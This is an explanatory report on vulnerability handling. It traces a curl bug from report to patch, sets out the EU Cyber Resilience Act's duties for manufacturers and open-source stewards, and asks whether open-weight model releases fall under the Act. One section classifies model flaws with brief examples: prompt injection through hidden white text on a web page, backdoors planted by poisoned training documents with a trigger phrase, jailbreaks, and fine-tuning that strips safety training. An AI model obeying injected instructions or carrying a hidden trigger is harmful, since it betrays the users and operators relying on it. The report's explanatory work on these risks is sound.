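# Vulnerability handling duties for releasers of open-weight AI models

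## How software vulnerabilities are handled, and what an open-weight release contains

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download and run. Its weights, the numbers set during training, are public, but its code and training data may or may not be. Examples include Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Mistral Large 3. The releaser is whoever first publishes the weights and decides on new versions. This may be a company, a university group or sometimes one person.

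Outsiders discover weaknesses in AI models after publication, as they do in other software. For ordinary software, a practice about thirty years old, coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), determines who receives the report, who repairs the product and when the public is told. The European Union has written parts of this practice into law. Its Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), Regulation 2024/2847, requires manufacturers of software and hardware to have a disclosure policy and to supply security updates. The Act places fewer demands on "stewards", the organisations that support open-source software, as Ruohonen and Timmers (2024) explain in *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act*. AI models have no such established practice. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) described the reporting of harms from AI as largely ad hoc. How much of CVD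 could carry over to open-weight models depends on what each of its steps requires and on what a releaser publishes.

### One software bug, from report to update

In software, a vulnerability is a weakness in a product that an attacker can exploit. Someone who finds one has to choose whom to tell. Ruohonen and Timmers describe direct disclosure as a private negotiation between the finder and the vendor, and others may never hear of it. In full disclosure, the finder publishes at once, often to pressure a vendor who would otherwise do nothing, and attackers learn of the weakness before anyone has a patch. Coordinated disclosure has become the standard compromise. The finder reports the weakness privately, and the vendor has a fixed period to repair it before it is published. Ruohonen and Timmers reserve the term for cases in which an intermediary helps, such as a national computer security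 incident response team or a commercial bug-bounty platform. Many open-source projects use it more loosely, for any case in which the finder and the project follow an agreed timetable.

A small bug in curl shows how vulnerabilities are usually handled. curl is a free tool for transferring data over networks, and thousands of applications include its library, libcurl. On 5 August 2026, Stephan Zeisberg of Security Research Labs reported that libcurl could, in rare circumstances, continue using a piece of memory after freeing it. This error, called a use-after-free, often just crashes the program, but at worst an attacker controls what the program finds in that memory. According to curl's advisory, *HTTP/2 server push UAF* (2026), an application had to switch on two particular options, connect to a server that sent it content it had not requested, and accept that content. The project rated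 the severity low.

At that time curl took reports through a private page on HackerOne, a bug-reporting platform. The next step is acknowledgement. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* advises maintainers to reply within one or two days, before anyone has judged the report. curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that its team of seven usually replied within the hour. But even acknowledgement depends on maintainers being available, and in July 2026 the curl maintainers, exhausted, stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the whole month. A footnote to *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued with four partner agencies, accepts that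 expectations vary for open-source maintainers.

The maintainers then triage the report, deciding whether it describes a vulnerability at all. OpenSSF's test is whether the problem compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or systems. If the software works as designed, or has a bug that doesn't affect security, the maintainers close the security report and explain why. Most reports to curl are closed at this stage. To triage a report, maintainers need to be able to reproduce the problem and know what the software is supposed to do. Curl's documentation usually describes the intended behavior.

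Stenberg wrote the patch for Zeisberg's bug. Under the practice he had described the year before, fixes for low- and medium-severity bugs went into the public code early, with no mention of security, to allow time for testing before the next release. Fixes for more serious bugs stayed private until about 48 hours before the release.

While this work goes on, the report is kept secret for an agreed period, called an embargo. The mailing list through which distributors of open-source operating systems share such reports allows embargoes of at most 14 days. CERT/CC, a US coordination centre, publishes 45 days after the report even if no fix exists, with a few exceptions, and Google's policy sets 90 days. During an embargo, attackers may find the same weakness while users know nothing of it. "Long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk," CISA and its partners wrote in their guidance, which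 TechInformed reported in *Cyber agencies push disclosure beyond the reporting inbox*.

Zeisberg's bug waited 28 days. On 15 September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a much worse one, a use-after-free that could, with difficulty, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), Stenberg announced that a fix would come on 14 October and withheld all details until then, though operating-system distributors and paying customers were to hear earlier. Since 26 October, the project has handled low- and medium-severity reports in the open instead of under embargo, as Stenberg describes in *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026). It made the change because the maintainers could not keep up with the volume of reports, many of them produced by AI tools. Stenberg concedes that this gives attackers a slightly longer window, and therefore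 limits the practice to bugs that are "not terrible".

Each publicly known vulnerability gets a number in the CVE catalogue, so that scanners, distributors and customers can tell they are dealing with the same one. curl can issue its own numbers, and the copy of the record in Lutra Security's *HTTP/2 server push UAF* (2026) shows that it reserved CVE-2026-18924 on the day the report arrived. On 2 September, curl released version 8.22.0 along with an advisory that credited Zeisberg, listed the affected versions (7.44.0 to 8.21.0) and linked to the code change that introduced the mistake. In order of preference, curl advised users to upgrade, apply the patch and rebuild, or avoid the feature. Users can act on this information only if they can find out which version they run.

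Many users cannot install the fix themselves, or have to wait for somebody else, because most copies of curl reach them through an intermediary. Two days after the release, Amazon Linux's *CVE-2026-18924* (2026) listed the fix as pending for all three editions. Later, when the next curl version was in preparation, Debian's *CVE-2026-18924* showed the development branches as fixed but two released editions, bookworm and trixie, as vulnerable. In *There's a libcurl.dll in my system32* (2026), Stenberg describes how a large US power company asked the project to update a libcurl file that a scanner had found on its Windows machines. He had to refuse because an application had installed the file, and only that application's maker could safely replace it.

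The sequence assumes that one party can produce a fix and that users can install it. When no complete fix is available, OpenSSF advises that a partial patch is better than none if it makes the attack much harder and the maintainers say plainly that it is partial. If they have no patch, they should disclose the vulnerability anyway and describe any workarounds, because users are better off knowing. Users' ability to install the fix matters just as much, because attackers can usually work out the attack from a published fix, which may leave users who cannot install it more exposed than before.

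### The files in a model release

A model release is a folder of files. The weights, which are long tables of numbers, take up most of the space. At two bytes per number, a model with seven billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes. The tokenizer cuts text into numbered pieces for the model to process and turns the model's output back into text. A configuration file records dimensions such as the number of layers, so that a program can assemble the weights correctly. The chat template is a short script that joins the operator's instructions, the user's messages and the earlier replies into one long text, in the layout used during training. Some releases also include loading code, a few program files that the user's computer executes to load a design the standard libraries do not yet support.

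The model card accompanies the release and describes the model's purpose, test results and known limits. Cards vary in quality, which matters because triage requires a statement of what the product should do. Cattell and colleagues propose longer cards that set out a model's intent and scope, to provide a baseline for judging reports.

Most releasers keep the training data and code private. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things a developer can publish: the weights, the data and the "pipeline", meaning the code and documentation needed to understand how the model was made. Only the weights are public for Llama 4 and Qwen 3. All three are public for a few models, including OLMo from the research institute Ai2.

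Even then, the weights are not much like source code. A programmer can read curl's source and cheaply rebuild the program from it, but nobody can tell from a table of weights which numbers cause which behaviour. Training twice on the same data gives different weights, and very few organisations could afford to repeat a leading model's training. curl's maintainers could identify the single change that introduced Zeisberg's bug, but a model's behaviour usually cannot be traced to one change.

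### From the releaser to the user

People mostly download models from a host, a platform such as Hugging Face that stores the files and gives each model a page. Many then rework the model they downloaded. Some compress it by storing each weight less precisely, which is called quantisation. At four bits per weight, the 14-gigabyte model shrinks to about 3.5 gigabytes and fits on a laptop. Others fine-tune it, which means training it further, perhaps to improve its Finnish or teach it a company's style. Both groups upload the results under their own names, and other people rework those. An integrator, a business that builds someone else's model into its own product, may start from any of these copies. The end user sees only the product and may not know which model is inside.

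After release, the releaser can still replace the files on its own page at the host, post a warning there or take the page down. It also decides whether to publish a new version, and if it runs the model as an online service, it can filter that service's output. None of these steps changes the copies people have already downloaded. Anyone with the files and a strong enough computer can keep running the model, which Zingg and colleagues count as a benefit to users because no supplier can cut them off. For the same reason, the releaser cannot impose an output filter on people who run the model themselves.

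curl's maintainers have no power of recall either, as the power company found. The doubt peculiar to models is whether anyone can make a corrected version that holds up, and whether it would do any good to people who have already fine-tuned the old one.

### Three classes of flaw

The term "flaw" is broader than "vulnerability" and covers any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows someone to violate a safety, security or other policy. People disagree about how many flaws are also vulnerabilities, but flaws can be sorted by where they arise regardless.

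Some vulnerabilities are in the files and code around the weights. For example, the header of a weight file might give a length far greater than the file's real size, so that the loading program crashes when it tries to read that far. This is an ordinary software bug, and a programmer can correct the file or make the program check the length first. A more serious problem is that weight files in Python's older "pickle" format can contain instructions that the computer executes when it opens them. The newer Safetensors format holds only numbers and a short description of them. Cattell and colleagues call reports about such components infrastructure reports, and give as examples CVE entries for NumPy, TensorFlow and PyTorch, general-purpose libraries on which many models depend. Bugs in these libraries are for the library's maintainers to fix, since the releaser is not able to.

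Flaws in a model's behaviour under attack are different, because they can exist even when every file loads and runs as intended. For example, a user asks a model to summarise a web page of jam recipes. The page's author has hidden a line in white type telling any AI system to end with the word "marmalade", and the summary ends with that word. This is called prompt injection. The model receives the user's request and the page as one stream of text, and it does not reliably separate the instructions it should follow from those it should not.

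A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is introduced earlier, during training. For example, a model might answer normally until the phrase "blue teapot" appears, then switch to French. Zingg and colleagues note that a few poisoned documents in the training data are often enough to create a backdoor. An outsider can plant these documents on websites that developers commonly copy, so a releaser may unknowingly publish a model with a backdoor. This class also includes jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its safety training should have prevented.

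The remaining class is safeguards that further training can remove. Suppose a releaser has trained a model never to swear. A user downloads it and fine-tunes it on a small collection of dialogue that contains swearing, and the model then swears. According to Zingg and colleagues, anyone who holds the weights can strip out safety training at low cost. Nobody has attacked the user, who changed a copy on their own machine, and the releaser's original is unchanged. The method is ordinary fine-tuning, which a clinic might also use to teach the model medical vocabulary.

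## How the Cyber Resilience Act came to give open-source stewards lighter duties

curl's maintainers answer security reports voluntarily, which is why they could stop for a month in July 2026 without breaking any law. The European Union wanted something firmer for products on its market. The trouble was that commercial products contain a great deal of free software, written by people who sell nothing and may never learn which companies use their work. Legislators had to decide how much of the burden of handling vulnerabilities those people should carry. The dispute ran from 2022 to the end of 2023, and the compromise created a new legal role, the open-source software steward.

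### The dispute over "commercial activity"

The European Commission proposed the Act in 2022, listed as COM(2022)454 in EU Monitor's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024). Many products had vulnerabilities that manufacturers patched inconsistently or not at all, and buyers could not tell which products were secure. Both problems still appear in the opening recital of the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024). (Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. They guide its interpretation but create no duties.) The Commission's remedy was to make whoever puts a product on the EU market responsible for its security during development and for years afterwards.

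Like other EU product rules, the proposal applied only to products supplied in the course of a "commercial activity". Free software is hard to classify under this test because a developer may give the program away and earn money from support contracts, or accept donations, or write it during working hours for an employer that uses it. The proposal exempted free software "developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial activity", a passage that ITPro's *Reprieve for open source industry as agreement reached on Cyber Resilience Act* still quoted when the negotiations ended. But the proposal also treated paid technical support as a possible sign of commercial activity, so the exemption was least certain for developers who had found a modest way to fund their work. This notion of commercial activity was the sticking point, according to Fermigier (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, an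 article on the French free-software site LinuxFr.org.

Open-source organisations protested against the bill twice in 2023. In April, as ITPro reported, a number of industry bodies objected to making developers liable for vulnerabilities in their software and warned of a "chilling effect". TechRadar's *Open source foundations unite on common standards for EU's Cyber Resilience Act* describes the same fear, that developers would stop releasing their work. In July, shortly before a vote in the European Parliament, opponents called the bill a "death knell" for open-source development in Europe. Some suspected that lawmakers were deliberately ignoring them.

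"Death knell" was an exaggeration for hobbyists, since the proposal already excluded people who took no money. The worry was more reasonable for a foundation with paid staff or a two-person firm that lived on support contracts. Either might have had to assess its software's conformity, document it and guarantee updates for every company that had downloaded it free of charge. Neither could have recovered these costs through the price of the software, as a manufacturer can.

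Legislators had reason not to exempt free software altogether, because much of it ends up in commercial products, and attackers can exploit a hole in a widely used library whether or not its developer was paid. A blanket exemption would also have left nobody answerable for a large part of what companies sell, unless those companies took responsibility themselves.

Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached agreement on 30 November 2023. Nicola Danti, Parliament's lead negotiator, said they had "addressed the concerns of the open source community" while keeping the law ambitious. The steward role came out of long discussions between legislators and the open-source community, according to *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act* (Rybczynska, 2025), a post for the Eclipse Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Parliament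 approved the text on 12 March 2024 and the Council on 10 October. The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024.

### What each side obtained

The final text replaced the proposal's short exemption with several paragraphs of recitals, most of which narrow the meaning of commercial activity. Under recital 18, free software falls outside the Act if its manufacturer does not monetise it. Funding from companies, code contributions from companies and regular releases do not in themselves make a project commercial. A component that other firms build into their products is covered only if its original maker monetises it. Non-profit organisations stay outside the Act if they spend everything they earn, after costs, on non-profit aims.

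The Act places no duties on people who contribute code to a project they are not responsible for. If a carmaker pays an engineer to improve a free library that somebody else runs, neither the carmaker nor the engineer is responsible for the library itself. The carmaker is still responsible for the software in its cars under whatever rules apply to cars.

Free software can still be commercial. Recital 15 lists four signs of commercial activity besides charging for the product itself: charging more than cost for technical support; using the software as a platform to earn money from other services; demanding personal data for purposes unrelated to the software's security, compatibility or interoperability; and accepting donations that exceed the costs of development and supply. Donations accepted without the intention of making a profit, however, should not count. Developers thus got a much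 clearer test than the proposal had offered, though it still depends on intent.

In return, legislators kept companies that sell software or hardware fully responsible for everything in the finished product, including free components whose developers have no legal duties. The main trade in the compromise moves the legal burden from the people who write shared code to the companies that earn money from it. Those companies must check the code, fix it and send their fixes back to its developers.

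That left the organisations in between, such as foundations that run the infrastructure for a widely used project without selling it. Legislators were unwilling to ignore them because of such software's "importance for cybersecurity" (recital 19), so they created the category of steward. Article 3, reproduced in full in cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Cyber Resilience Act*, defines a steward as a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that systematically gives sustained support to the development of specific free software intended for commercial activities, and that ensures the software's viability.

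This definition excludes individual maintainers, because an individual is not a legal person in this sense. Software that nobody intends for commercial use also has no steward, even if a large foundation supports it. A company can be a steward, since recital 19 expressly includes organisations that develop and publish free software in a business context. The recital's examples of sustained support include hosting the source code, managing the platform on which developers collaborate, and steering the project.

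Under recital 20 of the Act, hosting software on an open repository does not by itself make it available on the market. The repository's operator is therefore not a distributor unless it supplies the software as part of a commercial activity.

The arrangement covers only software that is "free and open-source" as the Act defines it, which means that its source code is openly shared and its licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it. The definition was written with ordinary programs in mind, and people disagree about whether a file of model weights meets it, or is software at all.

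### What manufacturers owe

Article 3 defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name or trademark, whether or not customers pay. Article 13 contains most of the manufacturer's duties. Before putting the product on the market, the manufacturer must assess its risks, design it to meet the security requirements in Part I of Annex I, write the technical documentation and demonstrate that the product conforms. The manufacturer may attach the CE marking, which shows that a product meets EU requirements, only after completing these steps. It must also handle the product's vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years.

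Part II of Annex I defines vulnerability handling, and most of it resembles how curl already handles bugs. The manufacturer must publish an address for reports, enforce a policy on coordinated disclosure, test the product regularly and remedy vulnerabilities "without delay". It must distribute security updates securely and, except for some made-to-order products for businesses, free of charge. Once an update is out, the manufacturer must publish an advisory with the affected versions, the severity and the remedy. It may delay the advisory, if it can justify this, until users have had a chance to install the patch.

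Under Article 13, a manufacturer that has released a substantially modified version of its software may limit its fixes to the newest version, but only if users of older versions can move to it free of charge and without paying to change their hardware or software environment.

The manufacturer also keeps a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of at least the product's top-level components, but does not have to show it to customers. The US power company that found an old libcurl file on its Windows machines might therefore still have had to ask which application put it there, even if that application had complied with the Act.

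The rules on components matter most to open-source developers. If a company sells a home router that contains libcurl, Article 13(5) requires it to exercise due diligence so that libcurl does not compromise the router's security. Recital 34 suggests checking whether the component gets regular security updates, looking it up in vulnerability databases, or running additional tests. If the company finds a vulnerability in libcurl, Article 13(6) requires it to tell curl's maintainers and to remedy the problem in its own router, even if the maintainers have not yet replied. If it writes a fix, it must share the relevant code or documentation with them.

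Article 14 sets a separate duty to report a vulnerability to the authorities, but only when the manufacturer learns that it is being "actively exploited" in its product, which means there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in somebody's system without permission. If a researcher reports a bug privately and nobody is known to have used it, the manufacturer has to fix it but need not notify anyone under Article 14. Fermigier adds that a flaw in a component is reportable only if the product contains the vulnerable code and can reach it.

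Suppose the router company learns at nine on a Monday morning that criminals are exploiting a vulnerability in its product. It must send an early warning by nine on Tuesday and a fuller notification by nine on Thursday that describes the general nature of the vulnerability and any measures users can take. Its final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines also apply to severe incidents, such as an intrusion that lets someone insert malicious code into the product, but the final report is then due within a month of the 72-hour notification. In both cases the company must also inform affected users.

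The notification goes through a single platform to a national computer security incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally passes it on to its counterparts in the countries where the product is available. This could undermine an embargo, since more people learn about a vulnerability that may have no patch. Article 16 therefore lets the team delay circulation on justified security grounds, including when a coordinated disclosure is under way.

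These reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting. They cover products already on the market as well as new ones. According to Fermigier, the platform had no programming interface when it opened, so manufacturers had to type each report by hand into about twenty fields and could not add attachments. The Act's other duties on manufacturers apply from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then are exempt from those other duties unless someone substantially modifies them later.

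### What stewards owe

Article 24 sets out all of a steward's duties. The steward must adopt a cybersecurity policy and document it so that others can verify it. The policy must encourage the project's developers to develop securely, handle vulnerabilities effectively and report them voluntarily to the authorities. It must also cover documenting and fixing vulnerabilities, and promote sharing information about them within the open-source community. OpenSSF advises that in practice this means having a public policy, a process for reports and a single point of contact.

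The wording requires the steward to foster effective vulnerability handling by the developers, who may be volunteers it doesn't employ and cannot instruct, but not to fix anything itself. The steward also doesn't have to guarantee updates for a fixed period, assess the software's conformity or check the components. It cannot attach the CE marking to the software, so a company that builds the software into a product has no official mark to rely on.

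The steward must cooperate with market surveillance authorities, which are the national bodies that enforce product rules, and must give them its policy if they make a reasoned request. It also has some of the reporting duties in Article 14. It must report actively exploited vulnerabilities only to the extent that it is involved in developing the software, and severe incidents only to the extent that they affect systems it provides for development, such as the server that builds new versions.

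| Matter | Manufacturer | Open-source software steward |
|---|---|---|
| Security before release | Risk assessment, secure design, technical documentation, proof of conformity and CE marking (Article 13, Annex I Part I) | No such duties; may not attach the CE marking |
| Policy | Coordinated disclosure policy and a contact for reports (Article 13, Annex I Part II) | Documented cybersecurity policy that fosters secure development and vulnerability handling (Article 24(1)) |
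| Repair | Remedy vulnerabilities without delay; supply security updates, normally free of charge (Annex I Part II) | No duty to repair; the policy must cover how developers remedy vulnerabilities |
| Public information | Advisory once an update is available (Annex I Part II) | No duty to publish advisories; the policy must promote sharing within the open-source community |
| Components | Due diligence; report flaws to the component's maintainer and share any fix (Article 13(5) and (6)) | None |
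| Actively exploited vulnerabilities | Notify within 24 hours and 72 hours; final report within 14 days of a remedy being available (Article 14(1) and (2)) | Notify, to the extent involved in development (Article 24(3)) |
| Severe incidents | Notify within 24 hours and 72 hours; final report within a month of the second notification (Article 14(3) and (4)) | Notify, to the extent that the incident affects development systems the steward provides (Article 24(3)) |
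| Informing users | After an exploited vulnerability or a severe incident (Article 14(8)) | Only after a severe incident affecting those development systems (Article 24(3)) |
| Authorities | Supply evidence of conformity and cooperate on request (Article 13(22)) | Supply the policy and cooperate on request (Article 24(2)) |
| Fines | Up to EUR 15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Article 64(2)) | None (Article 64(10)) |

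The Act spares stewards the fines, but market surveillance authorities can still require a steward that neglects its duties to correct the failure. OpenSSF cites Article 52 as the source of this power.

Article 64(10) probably exempts stewards from all fines, but its drafting is untidy. It lifts the fines "referred to in" paragraphs 3 to 9, while the fine of up to EUR 15 million is in paragraph 2. A literal reader could argue that a steward still risks that fine if it fails to report under Article 14. This argument is weak because the same exemption protects small manufacturers that miss the 24-hour deadline, and the fine for missing it is also in paragraph 2. The literal reading would leave those manufacturers with no protection, which legislators can hardly have intended. Fermigier reads the provision as exempting stewards from every fine.

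Article 24 makes stewards subject to the paragraphs of Article 14 that require a notification, but it does not cite the paragraphs that set the 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines. OpenSSF's guide for stewards still includes the deadline for exploited vulnerabilities, and a cautious steward would follow it. Article 14 has applied since September 2026, but Article 24, which extends part of it to stewards, is not among the provisions that took effect early. On the text alone, stewards therefore have no duty to report until 11 December 2027. ENISA nevertheless prepared for their reports. The minutes of the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (2026) record that ENISA's demonstration of the platform in June 2026 included a workflow for a "manufacturer (or steward)".

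### The Commission's guidance of July 2026

Even with the longer recitals, many projects were unsure how the Act applied to them. The Commission published draft guidance on 3 March 2026, consulted on it until 13 April and adopted the final version on 27 July. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) notes that the final version came less than seven weeks before reporting began. The guidance doesn't bind courts or national authorities, but it will probably influence how those authorities enforce the Act.

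According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the Commission assigns responsibility for a piece of free software to whoever publishes it and has primary control over its development, releases and distribution. This is usually the maintainer. Someone who contributes code, even a lot of it, is not responsible if others decide what goes into a release. A manufacturer that builds the software into a product doesn't become responsible for the component's own compliance, but it must make its whole product comply.

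The Commission also explained that source code is openly shared only if the public can get it, whether from the original project or from somebody further down the chain. A company that gives the code only to paying customers cannot claim the treatment reserved for free software, even if it uses a recognised open-source licence. The Cybersecurity Coalition (2026), an industry group, had feared a narrower definition that would exclude ordinary ways of sharing code, and welcomed the change from the draft.

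A supplier who charges for the software is a manufacturer. A supplier can also become one by using the software to earn money from other products, or by requiring users to hand over personal data for purposes unrelated to security, compatibility or interoperability. OpenSSF's guide adds practical cases, such as charging for ready-to-run copies or for access to important updates. Merely offering support, training or consultancy that users may buy separately does not make the supplier a manufacturer. This looks more generous than recital 15, which treats support sold for more than it costs as a possible sign of commercial activity. It also addresses one of the main complaints about the original proposal.

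The Commission is similarly lenient about donations. A project can put a donation link on its website without showing an intention to make a profit, even if donations exceed the cost of producing the software. This reading resolves the tension within recital 15 in favour of developers. The exception is a donation that works as a price, such as a twenty-euro "donation" that users must make before they can download security updates.

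Many companies publish a free "community" edition of a program and sell a very similar one with extra features or guarantees. On the Commission's reading, the company is a manufacturer for the paid edition and has a steward's duties for the free one. An individual who does the same has no duties for the free edition, since only a legal person can be a steward. According to OpenSSF, an organisation that starts to charge for its software becomes a manufacturer from that moment, but not of the versions it previously gave away as a steward.

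This reading suits software companies, but its legal basis is weak. Fermigier points out that the English text defines a steward as a legal person "other than a manufacturer". Read strictly, this bars a company that manufactures any product from being a steward at all. The French text says "autre que le fabricant" ("other than *the* manufacturer"), which lets a company sell one product and act as steward for another, but not do both for the same product. The Commission's guidance allows both roles for two editions of one program, which neither language version permits on Fermigier's reading. All the language versions have equal legal force, and the Commission can revise its guidance at any time. Companies that take on both roles are therefore relying on a policy that a court might not accept.

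### Questions still open

It remains unclear how much support an organisation can give before it becomes a steward. A company might fix a few bugs each year in a library it uses, or lend a project some server space. The Cybersecurity Coalition asked the Commission to confirm that such incidental support does not make a company a steward, but the final guidance did not do so. The definition supports the Coalition's position, because it requires a steward to provide systematic and sustained support and to ensure the software's viability. A company that only fixes a few bugs does neither. Server space is a harder case, because recital 19 lists hosting as an example of sustained support. A company that fears taking on legal duties by accident could give less, which would hurt projects that depend on such help.

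Another difficulty, Rybczynska observes, is that the Act is written for stewards that impose policies on their projects, whereas many projects write their own security policies and look to the steward for coordination and infrastructure. A foundation can publish a policy, but volunteers may already have a different one and see no reason to change it. heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the Open Regulatory Compliance Working Group, which the Eclipse Foundation founded and whose members include Microsoft, Siemens, Red Hat and Bosch, has published a white paper on such questions. The paper cannot settle them, because an industry group has no authority to interpret the law.

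Manufacturers are waiting for harmonised standards, which are detailed technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Under Article 27, if a manufacturer follows such a standard, its product is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer can comply without a standard, but it must then show that its own methods are good enough. For some important products, including web browsers, password managers and operating systems, manufacturers must also use an outside assessor if there is no standard. Manufacturers of free software in these categories may still do the assessment themselves if they publish the technical documentation.

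At the expert group's meeting in June 2026, the Commission described the standards work as "progressing well". The general standard on principles and risk management was in its third assessment, but the Commission still hoped to resolve comments on the vulnerability-handling standard. By 13 September, according to Fermigier, the EU's Official Journal had not published a reference to any harmonised standard under the Act. The vulnerability-handling standard will show most clearly what regulators expect from a disclosure process.

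The attestation scheme in Article 25 is further behind. Under the compromise, a free library carries no CE marking, so every manufacturer that uses it must check it, and thousands may use the same one. The voluntary security attestation is meant to solve this problem, since one examination could serve them all. Recital 21 would let manufacturers, users and public authorities, as well as the developers, start or pay for an examination, so the project need not bear the cost.

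Article 25 allows the Commission to create such a scheme but does not require it to, and sets no deadline. In June 2026 the Commission called the scheme a priority and said it would soon receive a final report on it from a contractor, Null Point Studio. It also announced plans for an Open Source Maintenance Instrument in the EU's next long-term budget. Three months later there was still no scheme, and Fermigier listed who pays the maintainers among the unresolved questions. Manufacturers must begin their due diligence on free components on 11 December 2027, whether or not an attestation exists by then.

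## What current law asks of open-weight releasers

The Cyber Resilience Act has no provision on AI models. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, read the full enacted text and found that it mentions AI only to refer to the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has not filled this gap. The March draft of its *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) mentions AI in one paragraph, which says the Commission may later issue guidance on how the two laws interact. According to Orrick, the final July version goes no further. The January 2026 edition of the Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) has entries on aviation, machinery and health data, but none on the AI Act. Anyone who publishes weights therefore has to apply definitions written for ordinary programs.

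### Whether weights are a product

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers only "products with digital elements" that somebody supplies on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, and whose expected use involves a data connection to a device or network. The connection is the easiest condition to establish and excludes very little in practice, because Recital 9 counts links through files and programming interfaces, and a model can't run until another program loads its file. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, points out that the AI Act has no such condition, so in theory a model could fall under the AI Act but not the CRA.

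The definition of a product is much harder to apply. A product is hardware or software, and under Article 3 only something that "consists of computer code" is software. In its draft guidance, the European Commission explained that computer code generally means machine code, which a processor executes directly, or source code, which a programmer writes and a computer compiles or interprets. *Securing the Intangibles*, which the chip maker Microchip wrote after the final guidance appeared, gives the same explanation. Weights are neither, because they are numbers that a separate program multiplies with the user's input. On this reading, a Safetensors file is data, like a photograph, and a company that publishes it has not supplied software.

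*The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software*, by the law firm BCLP, reads "software" more broadly, to include every piece of code that enables someone to give orders to a computer. Weights come closer to that description, since they determine what the model does with an instruction. Most releases also include files that are clearly code, such as a chat template or loading scripts, and a weight file in the older pickle format can itself contain instructions. The law firm CMS cites researchers who found about 100 models on a large repository that ran malicious code as soon as a user loaded them. Under the narrow reading, the Act could cover the same weights in one file format but not in another.

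Article 12 of the CRA gives the broader reading some support. It coordinates the CRA with the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, which makes sense only if some AI systems are products with digital elements. But under recital 97 of the AI Act, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. Legislators could also name models explicitly, as they did in an AI Act recital, quoted in *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), that describes open-source AI components as "software and data, including models". The CRA, which the same institutions adopted a few months later, has no such phrase.

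The narrow reading fits the Act's wording better, but the broad reading fits its purpose, because a backdoor in a commercially supplied model can harm buyers just as a backdoor in a library can. Only the EU's Court of Justice can decide between them. Until it does, a company whose release includes loading code cannot safely assume that the whole folder is outside the Act. The question hardly matters for an integrator, because its finished product is software on either reading and it must assess the risks of everything inside.

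The answer will also matter less for models that are already public. The Commission's draft treats a version of a program as placed on the market when the manufacturer first offers it, and every later download as a copy of that version. If a company published a model in 2026 and somebody downloads it in 2030, the release still predates 11 December 2027, so normally only the reporting duties would apply, even if the weights are a product and the company is their manufacturer. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the final guidance adds that the reporting duties continue after support for a product ends, but the duty to fix vulnerabilities does not.

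### Whether weights can be free and open-source software

If weights are software, a releaser will usually want them to count as free and open-source software too. Only such software can have a steward, and only such software benefits from the generous rule that it is not commercial unless its maker monetises it. Other products offered free of charge are commercial whenever somebody supplies them in a business context. Microchip gives promotion as one business reason for giving software away.

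The Act's definition requires openly shared source code and a licence that grants "all rights" to use and rework it. It is unclear what counts as a model's source code. One answer is that the training data and training code are the source and the weights are the compiled result. Llama 4 and Qwen 3 would then fail the condition, because their developers published only the weights, while OLMo would meet it. The other answer is that the weights are their own source, because they are what people work on when they change a model. In the draft, the Commission requires access to source code because without it "it is not practically possible to modify or meaningfully reuse" software. This reasoning supports the second answer, perhaps more than the Commission intended, because people fine-tune and reuse models every day without having seen the training data. However, they cannot find the cause of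 a flaw by inspecting the weights, which is a serious objection to using the second answer in a law about security.

Other definitions of openness do not settle the point. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, requires an open-source AI system to include its code, its parameters and detailed information about the training data, though not always the data. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) finds no settled consensus on how open-source principles apply to weights. The EU's AI Act requires less than the Open Source Initiative does. According to *Open Source and AI*, a series by the French open-source consultancy inno3, the Act requires access to parameters and architecture under a free licence but does not guarantee access to the training data. A releaser could cite this as evidence of what the EU regards as open,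 though an opponent could reply that the CRA explicitly requires source code.

Licences are easier to judge. Alibaba published Qwen 3 and Mistral published Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that grants all the necessary rights. Meta's licence for Llama 4 is hard to describe as granting "all rights", because it requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, and its use policy withholds rights over the multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU. A licence that forbids only a few dangerous uses is less clear-cut, because the Commission's draft refers to use "without undue restriction" and does not list acceptable licences. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models under the AI Act are more definite, and deny the open-source exemption to licences that allow only research or limit the number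 of users. There is little reason to expect more leniency under the CRA.

If weights are not code, the releaser has no duties for them but cannot be their steward either. If weights are code and also their own source, a releaser that uses a permissive licence could be a steward, which has lighter duties than a manufacturer. The worst result for a company would be a court deciding that weights are code but that their source is the unpublished training material. The company then could not be a steward under any licence and would probably be a manufacturer.

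### Three releases

The following cases assume that weights are software and can be their own source.

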